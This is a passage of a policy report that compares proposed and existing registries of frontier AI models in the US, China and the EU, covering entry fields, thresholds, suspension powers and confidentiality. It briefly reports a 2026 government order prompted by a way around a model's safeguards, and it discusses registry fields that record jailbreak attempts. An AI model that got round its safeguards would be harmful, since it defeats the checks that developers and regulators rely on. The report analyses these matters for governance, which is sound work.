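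Any of these states can already make registration at home a condition of market access, as McKernon and colleagues propose for a national registry, and they would lose that power only if a treaty took it away. A developer would then gain little by registering somewhere lenient, although it might have to file in a dozen places. Lenient registries become a danger when registration is exclusive, so an international AI registry would do better to record models without deciding whose law applies to them.

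Even a registry with that modest role would need some of the fields shipping has developed. The first is a permanent identifier from an international body, so that a model can still be recognized after it is renamed or registered in another country. A developer could still retrain a model slightly and call it new, so the registry would need a rule for when an altered model keeps its identifier, and a field linking each new model to the one it came from.

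An entry should also list the model's past registrations, with dates and the reason each one ended. If one state strikes a model off after a serious incident, the next registrar should see that before accepting the model, and should ask the first state to confirm the deletion. The entry should name the beneficial owner too, because a developer could otherwise register each model through a separate company with no assets. New York's registry of large frontier developers has ownership fields, which the ships' synopsis record lacks.

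Better data fields won't stop a registry from accepting suspect ships if it wants their business. Gabon handed its ship registry to a private company based in the United Arab Emirates in 2018, and by 2024 shadow tankers had made it the fastest-growing registry in the world by tonnage. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho calls the number of ships joining such registries "impossible to miss". The European Union and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, but it seemed to carry on as before.

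## The proposal for a confidential national registry of frontier models

The most detailed proposal for an AI registry would have each government keep a confidential record of the most powerful models on its own market, so that officials know what exists before they decide what to regulate. It does not address nationality or jurisdiction. The proposal developed over three publications, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, contributed to all of them.

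*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) appeared four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed that a government set a threshold slightly above GPT-4. Developers of models beyond it would confidentially tell the registry each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model. It would then be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry, perhaps starting under existing law. The article discloses that Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. A year later, McKernon and colleagues expanded the proposal into a full design with fields and penalties. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) sets out the theory behind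 the registry and describes how it could serve as an off switch.

### Legibility

Hadfield takes the term "legibility" from James Scott, a political scientist who used it for the ways states make people and property visible to officials. Early states mapped plots of land and imposed surnames to tell who owed tax.

Hadfield argues that AI used to be fairly legible because a bank's credit-scoring system or a hospital's tumour detector did one job for an organisation that regulators already knew. But nobody can list in advance what people will build on general-purpose models, and scientists can't reliably predict how the models will behave. Private companies hold much of what is known about them, protected by trade secret law and confidentiality agreements. A regulator worried about a car can buy one and crash-test it, but access to a chatbot reveals little about how the developer trained the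 model or what the developer's own tests found. The problem is growing, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent.

Under this theory, Hadfield sets the threshold at the point where the state can no longer see, which need not be where models become dangerous. An entry therefore doesn't indicate whether a model is dangerous or safe. Scott's book is a slightly awkward source for the argument, because much of it concerns officials who trusted their simplified maps and did great damage. Officials with a registry could make a similar mistake by writing rules around the numbers it contains because those are the numbers they have.

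### Which models need an entry

McKernon and colleagues set four thresholds, and a model that meets any one of them needs an entry in the registry. They chose the thresholds to exclude every model released before 2024 but include the next generation.

| Measure | Threshold | Largest known in 2024 | Models since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | About 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | About 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
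| Training data | 10^14 tokens | 1.6 × 10^13 (Llama 3.1) | Often undisclosed |
| Active parameters | 10^12 | Probably below 10^12 | Often undisclosed |
| Compute for high-risk models | 10^23 FLOP, plus training mainly on a high-risk field or demonstrated ability to make harm there easier | No figure given | Probably many general-purpose models |

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biological weapons and design tools, cyber-attacks, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself.

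Developers have passed the compute threshold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known model. That estimate is five times the threshold. Outsiders often can't compare token and parameter counts with their thresholds, because developers increasingly withhold both figures.

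The token and parameter thresholds would catch some models that the compute threshold misses, namely smaller models with very long training and very large models with short training. By the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, a model trained on 10^14 tokens stays below 10^26 FLOP only if it has fewer than about 167 billion active parameters. A model with 10^12 active parameters stays below 10^26 FLOP only if it trains on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens.

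The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is now very low. The cluster of 50,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in little more than an hour. A low threshold makes sense for a specialised model trained on genetic sequences, but the wording also covers any model that demonstrably makes cyber-attacks easier. In June 2026, the US government objected to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. If finding such flaws counts as making attacks easier, the registry would have to include a large share of today's general-purpose models.

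Fixed thresholds also become outdated. The 2023 article set its threshold just above GPT-4. By December 2025, a single data centre could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and warns that its central estimates are probably too low. A registry could hold 148 entries, but officials would have trouble reading them all closely.

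Hadfield and colleagues reply that they always meant the threshold to move. Raising it would keep the list short, but models below the line are improving too. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. After two years, a developer could match a model first trained with 10^26 FLOP using between a sixth and an eighth of the compute. Hadfield can answer that by then the state would have learned about such models from earlier entries. This is reasonable if the registry's staff have studied those entries, so the proposal depends a good deal on how capable they are.

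### What an entry contains

The 2024 design limits the fields to information that officials need and developers mostly have already.

| Group | What the developer reports | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal and trade names, legal structure, registration or tax number, address and emergency contact; the family's name, each version's unique name, release date and market status | Finding the responsible company and the model in question |
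| Openness | Licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or source code | Knowing which models a developer can no longer withdraw |
| Size | Total parameters, within 10%, and average active parameters | A rough guide to capability |
| Training compute | FLOP used in all training, including fine-tuning, within 10% | A rough guide to capability |
| Training data | Number of tokens, within 5%, and types of data chosen from a list | A guide to capability and to high-risk uses, such as work with genetic data |
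| Architecture | General design, number and types of layers, external memory, types of input and output | Interpreting size and compute |
| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters used; whether the model runs on the developer's machines or a named cloud service | A guide to capability that reveals no locations |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, training data, source code and personal data | Judging the risk of theft and preparing future standards |
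| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests already carried out, including attempts to defeat the safeguards | Evidence of capabilities and risks |
| Uses | A plain description, main purposes, other major uses found in development, links to documentation | Aiming rules at particular uses |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, what triggers a response, and what the response is | Checking that someone would notice a problem and report it |

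The design allows a 10% error in compute relative to "an independent assessment" but does not say who would make that assessment. Companies disclose so little that outsiders such as Epoch AI often have to estimate compute from benchmark scores, so an assessor would need the developer's internal records.

Officials could at least check an entry's figures against one another. For a dense model, 6 × parameters × tokens should roughly equal the reported compute. But an acceptable entry can differ from the formula by nearly 30% if the parameters and tokens are both at the bottom of their permitted ranges and the compute is at the top. A larger gap might mean a false entry or a lot of fine-tuning, which counts toward the reported compute but isn't in the formula.

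The three proposals differ over whether developers should have to disclose where their training data comes from. McKernon and colleagues would not initially ask for the data's sources or copyright status, because they expect developers to fight the requirement, partly for fear of lawsuits. Hadfield's 2026 version asks for the "nature and sources" of the data. Officials would learn more from the sources, but this is also the information copyright owners would most want, and they would soon challenge the registry's confidentiality in court.

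The design lists ownership structure and liability insurance only as optional. This suits a registry meant for regulators, but a person seeking compensation would rank both among the most important information.

Developers may object to the burden of registering. McKernon and colleagues reply that an entry mostly reports existing information, and Hadfield adds that a well-run company ought to know these things about its own models anyway. That seems right for a large laboratory but is less convincing for a university group whose biology model crosses the 10^23 threshold, which may have no security team or formal monitoring to describe. A shorter form for small registrants would help, but the proposal does not include one.

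### When a new version needs a new entry

McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers register a whole family of models, so a new version would need a full entry only if it exceeds the family's most capable member by 20% in size, total training compute, amount of training data, or a dangerous ability such as carrying out cyber-attacks. Otherwise the developer would report only the version's name.

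Suppose a family's first model has 1 trillion parameters, 30 trillion training tokens and 2 × 10^26 FLOP of total training compute. The limits for later versions are then 1.2 trillion parameters, 36 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

1. The developer fine-tunes the model further and brings its total compute to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 15% above the first model, so the developer reports only a name.
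2. More fine-tuning produces a third version at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is 25% above the first model, which would require a full entry, but only about 9% above the second.

The result depends on which model sets the limit. The text refers to the most capable version in the family, which by now is the second, so the developer can again report only a name. Four successive increases of 19% would double the compute without a single full entry. The registry could prevent this by measuring each increase from the last full entry. Developers must also confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which should limit how long the figures stay out of date. (The authors considered the quarterly reports in a rule that the US government proposed in 2024 and thought them too frequent.)

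Companies have an obvious reason to put everything in one family. To discourage this, every member must have the same openness status and meet the same security requirements, and any future rule triggered by one member would apply to all of them. A family also closes to new versions two years after registration, because better methods would by then allow a far more capable model of the same size. (Another passage suggests requiring a full entry after three years, so the timing needs tidying up.)

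Even the 20% rule is rather loose, because at the rate of improvement the proposal cites, better methods bring the equivalent of 20% more compute in about ten weeks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses data on how well OpenAI's models predict text after their main training run, a measure that changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering. The compute field would count the later training, but no key measure counts the extra computation a reasoning model does for each answer, so a family's abilities could grow a lot without triggering a new entry. A test of dangerous abilities would detect such growth directly, but McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reliable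 tests did not yet exist.

### Buyers as enforcers

A developer that fails to register would face fines, either a share of annual turnover or a daily sum. The proposal relies more on customers, who would have to check that a model is registered before using it and could be fined themselves. American employers already have to check that new workers may legally work in the country, and pharmacies must check that prescriptions for controlled drugs come from licensed prescribers. An unregistered developer would lose its business customers, even if it sells to them from abroad, and the state wouldn't need many inspectors. McKernon and colleagues don't expect anyone to prosecute individual chatbot users. They suggest giving buyers six to twelve months to prepare.

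To make checking easy, the registry would give each model a unique identifier and each developer a digital certificate, like those that browsers use to recognise a genuine website. A buyer who finds no entry cannot tell whether the model is illegal or falls below the thresholds. McKernon and colleagues expect sellers to guarantee in their contracts that unregistered models are exempt. A seller can easily guarantee that a model is below the compute threshold, but can hardly promise that nobody will ever show it to be useful in a cyber-attack. A public list of models that the registry has confirmed as exempt would be safer for buyers, though it would create more work.

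### Suspension as an off switch

If buyers may use only registered models, the government can stop sales of a model by suspending its entry. Hadfield gives the example of one developer disclosing a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet tested for. Officials could suspend the models concerned while they investigate. For a suspension to take effect quickly, customers' software would have to check the registry continually, perhaps each time it sends a request to the model. A certificate checked only at purchase would still appear valid after the suspension.

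Even without a registry, a US government order has already led a developer to switch off two models. On 12 June 2026 the government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because that was the only way it could be sure of complying. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian technology site am.ee, reports that running Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, requests from customers' own software failed, and new sessions in Anthropic's products moved to another model. If a registry check on every request blocked a model, the loss of access would be just as abrupt for any business without a substitute ready.

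According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the flaws found using it were minor and already known. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* the company's further objection that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with officials on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland note in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the order raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model.

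A registry statute could have given officials an explicit power to suspend a model, and test results from every developer would have let them check whether other models could find the same flaws. But the three proposals say very little about what evidence a suspension requires, how much notice a developer gets or where it can appeal. Hadfield refers only to "significant enough risks". Because a suspension can cut off a product that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people use, a legislature would need to settle those points before anyone used the power.

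### Who may read the records

Under the 2024 design, only approved people within government may read an entry. Everyone else can use a public search page only to check whether a developer has registered a given model. The 2023 article contrasts this confidentiality with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

The registry would be confidential for several reasons. Training methods and data are commercially valuable, and competitors who learned about them might race to catch up and neglect safety. Criminals could use test results to learn what a model can do and how to get around its safeguards. McKernon and colleagues also admit that the choice is partly tactical, because a private registry faces less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers, so a government can set one up faster. Hadfield compares the registry to a tax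 authority, which sees a company's accounts without publishing them, and treats public transparency as a separate goal for other laws.

Secrecy would make the registry less accurate, because nobody outside government could catch a false entry. Outside experts could measure the gaps in the UN's space register because anyone may read it. Secrecy also fits badly with the 2024 report's suggestion that registries could help governments share information quickly in an international emergency. If only one government's approved staff may read the entries, another state would need a separate agreement to see them, and the proposal does not say which fields such an agreement should cover.

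A confidential registry is also an attractive target for spies. McKernon and colleagues raise this risk, citing the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. In response, they limit what the registry collects, leaving out model weights and the location of data centres and requiring only a general account of a model's architecture. This removes some of the most dangerous material, but not all of it. Developers would still report successful attempts to defeat a model's safeguards in the evaluation fields and describe their own defences in the security fields. A thief could get both for every leading laboratory from one database. The registry could instead store a summary and have officials read the full results at the developer's premises, which would be slower but much safer.

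### Published weights and unreleased models

If a model's weights have been openly published, a suspension could make it illegal for businesses to keep using the model, but it couldn't delete the copies already downloaded, and people with bad intentions would keep theirs. McKernon and colleagues reply that registration comes before release, so the government at least learns that the weights are about to become public. But they set no minimum notice period, so a developer could register a model and publish its weights the same day.

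Hadfield leaves open whether a company that runs downloaded weights for its own use should have to check the registry. The 2026 paper says open-weight models are currently too small to count as frontier models, but that was never going to be true for long. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. An open successor could reach the point of needing an entry under the 2024 design with less than three times as much compute.

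Models that a company uses but never releases are a more serious problem, because the duty to register begins only with public deployment. The 2023 article wanted governments to learn who was *training* the most advanced models, so the later design meets only part of the original aim. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if developers lose control of it during testing or someone steals the weights. They still chose to require registration only at deployment because early information is unreliable, many experimental models never reach the public, and following models through development would take much more government capacity. In the long run, they want governments to have information about models in development too.

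The delay matters more now than it did in 2024. Mowshowitz's post describes a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. A registry that required entries only at release would include the first two models but miss the strongest, even though the argument from legibility is that the state can't see what companies have built internally. Requiring a short notice when a company starts using a model internally, with the full entry due before release, would fix much of this problem. The notice could list only the developer, the model's identifier, its estimated compute and a contact, none of which requires finished tests.

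## China's filing of algorithms and generative AI services

McKernon and colleagues want to keep registration separate from licensing. China's registry of generative AI services grew out of rules that only required companies to file information, but it now works as a permit to launch. The procedure is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record with an authority, and Chinese law normally distinguishes it from a licence.

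The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, keeps two sets of records. One covers algorithms, which companies file under rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and rules on "deep synthesis" from January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes deep synthesis as including software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. The other covers generative AI services, under interim measures in force since 15 August 2023. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot needs both filings, while a product with no generative functions needs only the algorithm filing.

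### Who has to file

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". 李 and 徐, in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, take the definition of these services from separate rules on security assessments. It covers forums, blogs, chatrooms, short videos, live streams and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), and products with any of these as an added feature. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for particular activities. The provider of a consumer chatbot could hardly be sure that its service falls outside this definition.

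The filing requirement doesn't depend on a model's size or capability. A company could train the most powerful model in China and use it internally without filing it as a generative AI service. The interim measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) exempt companies and research institutes that don't offer such a service to the public in China. The registry therefore leaves out unreleased models, a gap it shares with the 2024 proposal.

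The recommendation rules require the company providing the service to file. The deep synthesis rules extend the duty to "technical supporters", so a company that supplies a model to other businesses must file too, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains. Local officials may read the duty more broadly. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, says that every business that uses recommendation algorithms to serve users in China must file, but the article quoted in a comment on the same page limits the duty to services that could influence or mobilise the public.

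### Filing an algorithm

A provider has ten working days after it starts offering the service to file through the CAC's website. The form asks for the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text that the provider proposes to publish. Han Kun lists five types:

- generating or synthesising content;
- personalised recommendation;
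- ranking and selection;
- search and filtering;
- dispatch and decision-making.

Guangzhou's guide adds a signed undertaking and an account of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm safety.

The public record is much shorter. The February 2024 list of deep synthesis algorithms, reproduced in ChinaZ's *网信办发布第四批深度合成服务算法备案信息 小米大语言模型算法等在列*, gives each algorithm's name, the company and its role, the product, the main use and a filing number. One document-scanning app appears three times because its owner filed separate algorithms for erasing handwriting from images, answering questions about documents and extracting text. The list includes nothing about training data or test results.

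### Filing a generative AI service

The second filing takes longer because officials in two tiers of government review it:

1. The company assesses the service's security and prepares its documents. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal article from 2026, says that these usually explain where the model came from, its training data, its abilities, the safety measures and how the company controls content.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province.
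3. The provincial office passes the application up to the national CAC.
4. National authorities review it.
5. If the service passes, the CAC publishes its filing number.
6. The company displays the model's name and number prominently in its product or on the product's details page.

A national standard on basic safety requirements, in force since November 2025, guides the assessment. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the final text is much more detailed than an earlier draft. For example, developers should have procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have explicit permission. The translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

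The standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 that illustrates the tests. The company had to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a separate set that it was supposed to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which included questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model therefore had to discuss these subjects and give answers that the assessors would accept, rather than avoid politics altogether.

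Mercedes-Benz went through this process with the voice assistant for its Chinese cars. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), the city recommended the model for filing, several national authorities reviewed it, and it became the first model from a foreign company to be "approved for operation" in Beijing. Reviews in the city seem to be getting faster, which GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) attributes to the city's one-to-one guidance for applicants.

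### Products that call a filed model

A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure, which officials call registration (*dengji*). The company mainly tells the local CAC office who runs the product, which model it uses, what it offers and how the company will keep it safe. The company doesn't repeat the review of the underlying model, because that has already been done.

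According to Mondaq's article, registration is normally still enough if a company writes its own prompts, connects the model to a database of documents or sets the format of answers. The company needs a full filing if it fine-tunes the model so heavily that it controls what is effectively a separate model, or if it runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public. No published rule sets how much fine-tuning is too much. Officials would look at whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially, and who controls the model and answers for its output. The European Commission's test of one-third of the original training compute is cruder, but a company can calculate it in advance.

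In December 2026, the cyber bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security said that a company offering the public a service that calls a filed model is itself a service provider, and must register and carry out its own security assessment. The bureau rejected many companies' assumption that the model's developer has already done everything necessary. IThome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports the statement.

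### Apple's entry

The first public list of generative AI services, from April 2024, gave each model's name, filer, territory and filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. The CAC's July 2026 notice on AI services for phones also included the filing date and the intended device. Apple's entry combines information from that notice with the filing number Apple later added to its phones' regulatory records, as reported in IThome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026).

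| Field | Entry | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Apple Intelligence | Which service the entry covers |
| Filer | Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) Co., Ltd. | Which company answers to the Chinese authorities |
| Number | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | A code for matching the service to other records |
| Filing date | 8 July 2026 | When it completed the procedure |
| Intended use | Apple phones | Which devices the filing covers |

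The filer is a Shanghai company, so the authorities have a responsible party within their jurisdiction even though the technology's owner is American. The filing number can also be used to trace which models a product uses. Apple's own entry doesn't mention Alibaba, but Apple's updated records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later phones list Apple's number and two belonging to Alibaba's models. Alibaba has said its Qwen model will be part of Apple Intelligence in China.

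According to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple's filing also covered tablets and laptops by 9 November, so permission evidently depends on the device as well as the model.

Apple's number ends in a string of digits, the first eight of which look like a date, 16 June 2025. If that is when Apple applied, the review took nearly thirteen months, far longer than Beijing's reported average of two months. Apple might have needed that long to arrange Alibaba's part in the service, or the authorities might have taken longer over an American company, but the public entry doesn't show the reason.

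### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 products had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the earlier totals and the additions during 2025, which can be used to calculate the totals at the end of 2024.

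| Date | Services filed nationally | Products registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registration, the lighter route, is now growing faster, with 224 new registrations in September and October against 133 new filings. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) cautions that the totals count services, not models or companies, since one company can file several services and several services can use the same model. The CAC's notice gives no total for algorithms, which the regulator has listed separately.

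The authorities have also extended the system to new kinds of product. In July 2026 they announced the first seven filings for AI that runs on phones, from Apple, Huawei, vivo, Xiaomi, Nubia, OPPO and Samsung. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, rules took effect the same month for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The CAC's autumn notice includes one such service. Separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the national planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law.

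### How a filing became a permit

The interim measures don't explicitly require a licence. They require providers whose services could influence or mobilise the public to carry out a security assessment and complete the filing procedure in the 2022 algorithm rules. That procedure allows a company to file up to ten working days after launch, but in practice generative AI companies have to file first. The state-run Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reports that the measures require filing before a service reaches the public. Apple announced Apple Intelligence in 2024 but could not offer it in mainland China, and repeatedly said that the launch date depended on regulators' approval, according to UDN's *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？*. The security assessment probably allows regulators to delay a launch, because officials who must examine a report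 can withhold a filing number until they are satisfied with it.

A company without a filing number also has trouble distributing its product. A national campaign that began in April 2026 made unfiled models one of its first targets. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, though the campaign also covered weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Huawei added a check of generative AI filings to its app store, similar to the check McKernon and colleagues want buyers to make against the registry they propose.

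Even the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau called filing an admission procedure, "not proof of safety". Its officers had inspected models and services that had already filed or registered, and found problems with the sources, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies. One leading developer knew nothing about the qualifications or training of the contractors who labelled its data. More than 200 services had not followed the national cybersecurity protection scheme. None of this appeared in the published lists, and the review before launch had either missed these problems or not prevented them.

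The stated aims of the interim measures are to encourage the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The measures also say that the state gives equal weight to development and security. The authorities check some things that would concern any government, such as whether a company had permission to use personal data.

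Critics see the filing as part of China's control of information. ABC Color describes the rules as part of Beijing's system of internet control, and notes that providers must respect "core socialist values" and avoid generating prohibited content. The design of the registry supports this criticism. The duty to file depends on a service's power to influence or mobilise the public, and the 2024 tests scored political answers. The registry also exempts powerful internal models while asking for three filings from a scanning app, which a government would have less reason to do if it were mainly worried about dangerous capabilities.

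The cyber bureau made a related complaint in December, finding that most operators put their protective effort into making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over what happened to their outputs and data. This is roughly what one would expect when permission to launch depends heavily on how a model answers test questions.

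## The European Union's notifications and public database

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, creates two records. Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, so that officials know which models might cause harm on a large scale. Companies that sell AI for sensitive uses, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, must enter each product in a database that is mostly open to the public and is meant to let people look up systems that affect decisions about them.

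### Notifying the Commission of a model

The Act gives extra duties to providers of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group above 10^25 FLOP. The official text of the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that it will.
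2. The provider sends the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.
3. It may add arguments that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
4. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, it rejects them and the model counts as having systemic risk.
5. The Commission publishes a list of these models and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property.

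The two-week deadline can pass before training starts. The model in the earlier example needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and trains for about 56 days, so it passes 10^25 on the fifth day. But its developer knew it would when it reserved the 50,000 chips. The Act's drafters intended this. A recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble), which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* prints beside the articles, notes that developers allocate compute in advance and so can predict whether they will pass the threshold. It adds that early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance is harder to secure after release.

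Article 52 prescribes no other fields, so the notification doesn't have to include a permanent identifier, the training location or any earlier model the new one is based on. An official learns that a company has a model, or will soon have one, and roughly how much compute it takes.

The notification is what land registries call declarative, meaning that it records a status the model already has. The duties for systemic risk, including testing, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents, arise from the model's capabilities, so a developer can't avoid them by failing to notify. The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It considers factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Designation does create the status, and the provider must wait six months and give new reasons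 before asking for a reassessment.

### The list of models

The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty took effect. A transition period may be part of the reason. According to the European Commission, general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 come under the Act only from August 2027, so a list published now could omit some well-known models. Trade secrecy is a less convincing reason, at least for released models, because their developers advertise the names.

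An outsider can consult the list of companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, but it doesn't identify their models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The official list of models may not add much detail when it comes out, since Article 52 doesn't specify what it must show about each one.

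### What else the AI Office can obtain

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can get far more than a notification contains. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and hand it over on request, unless the model is open source and has no systemic risk. Annex XI of the Act, whose amended text stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires it to cover:

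- the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, distribution and licence;
- its architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output;
- the training methods, with the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it;
- training compute, training time and energy use.

For a model with systemic risk, the provider adds its evaluation methods and results, its adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and any changes made to align or fine-tune the model.

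This is close to the entry that McKernon and colleagues designed, and it includes the sources of training data, which they left out. The main difference is that each company keeps its own file until officials ask for it. There is therefore no central database to steal, but an official who wants to compare models has to request each file separately.

Companies that follow the code of practice send some information without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model and its behavior, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and documents its risk assessment and safeguards. The company must update the report if that reasoning no longer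 holds. A provider that hasn't signed the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The AI Office could enforce the model rules from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. An article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (张颖, 2026), that is the day Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed them.

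Mondaq's article describes two sets of requests. One asked how providers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats and monitor them after release, and whether independent evaluators test them. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked them for those summaries and an explanation of how they comply with copyright law. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

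The Commission did not name the recipients, although Arab48 reports that some were Chinese. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission left out some providers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them. Many of the 30 companies in the second set probably have no model above 10^25 FLOP. They would have had nothing to notify, so the AI Office would have had to find them without a registry.

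The Office also depends on others to find models that providers should have notified it about but didn't. According to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, the EU has added 38 people to the Office's staff and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in technology companies. An employee may well be the only person able to report a secret training run.

### A representative inside the EU

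Most leading developers have their headquarters outside the EU, where its officials can't simply turn up with an order. Under Article 54, such a provider must appoint a representative established in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must:

- check that the provider has written the Annex XI documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market;
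- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge whether the provider complies;
- cooperate with any action that the authorities take over the model.

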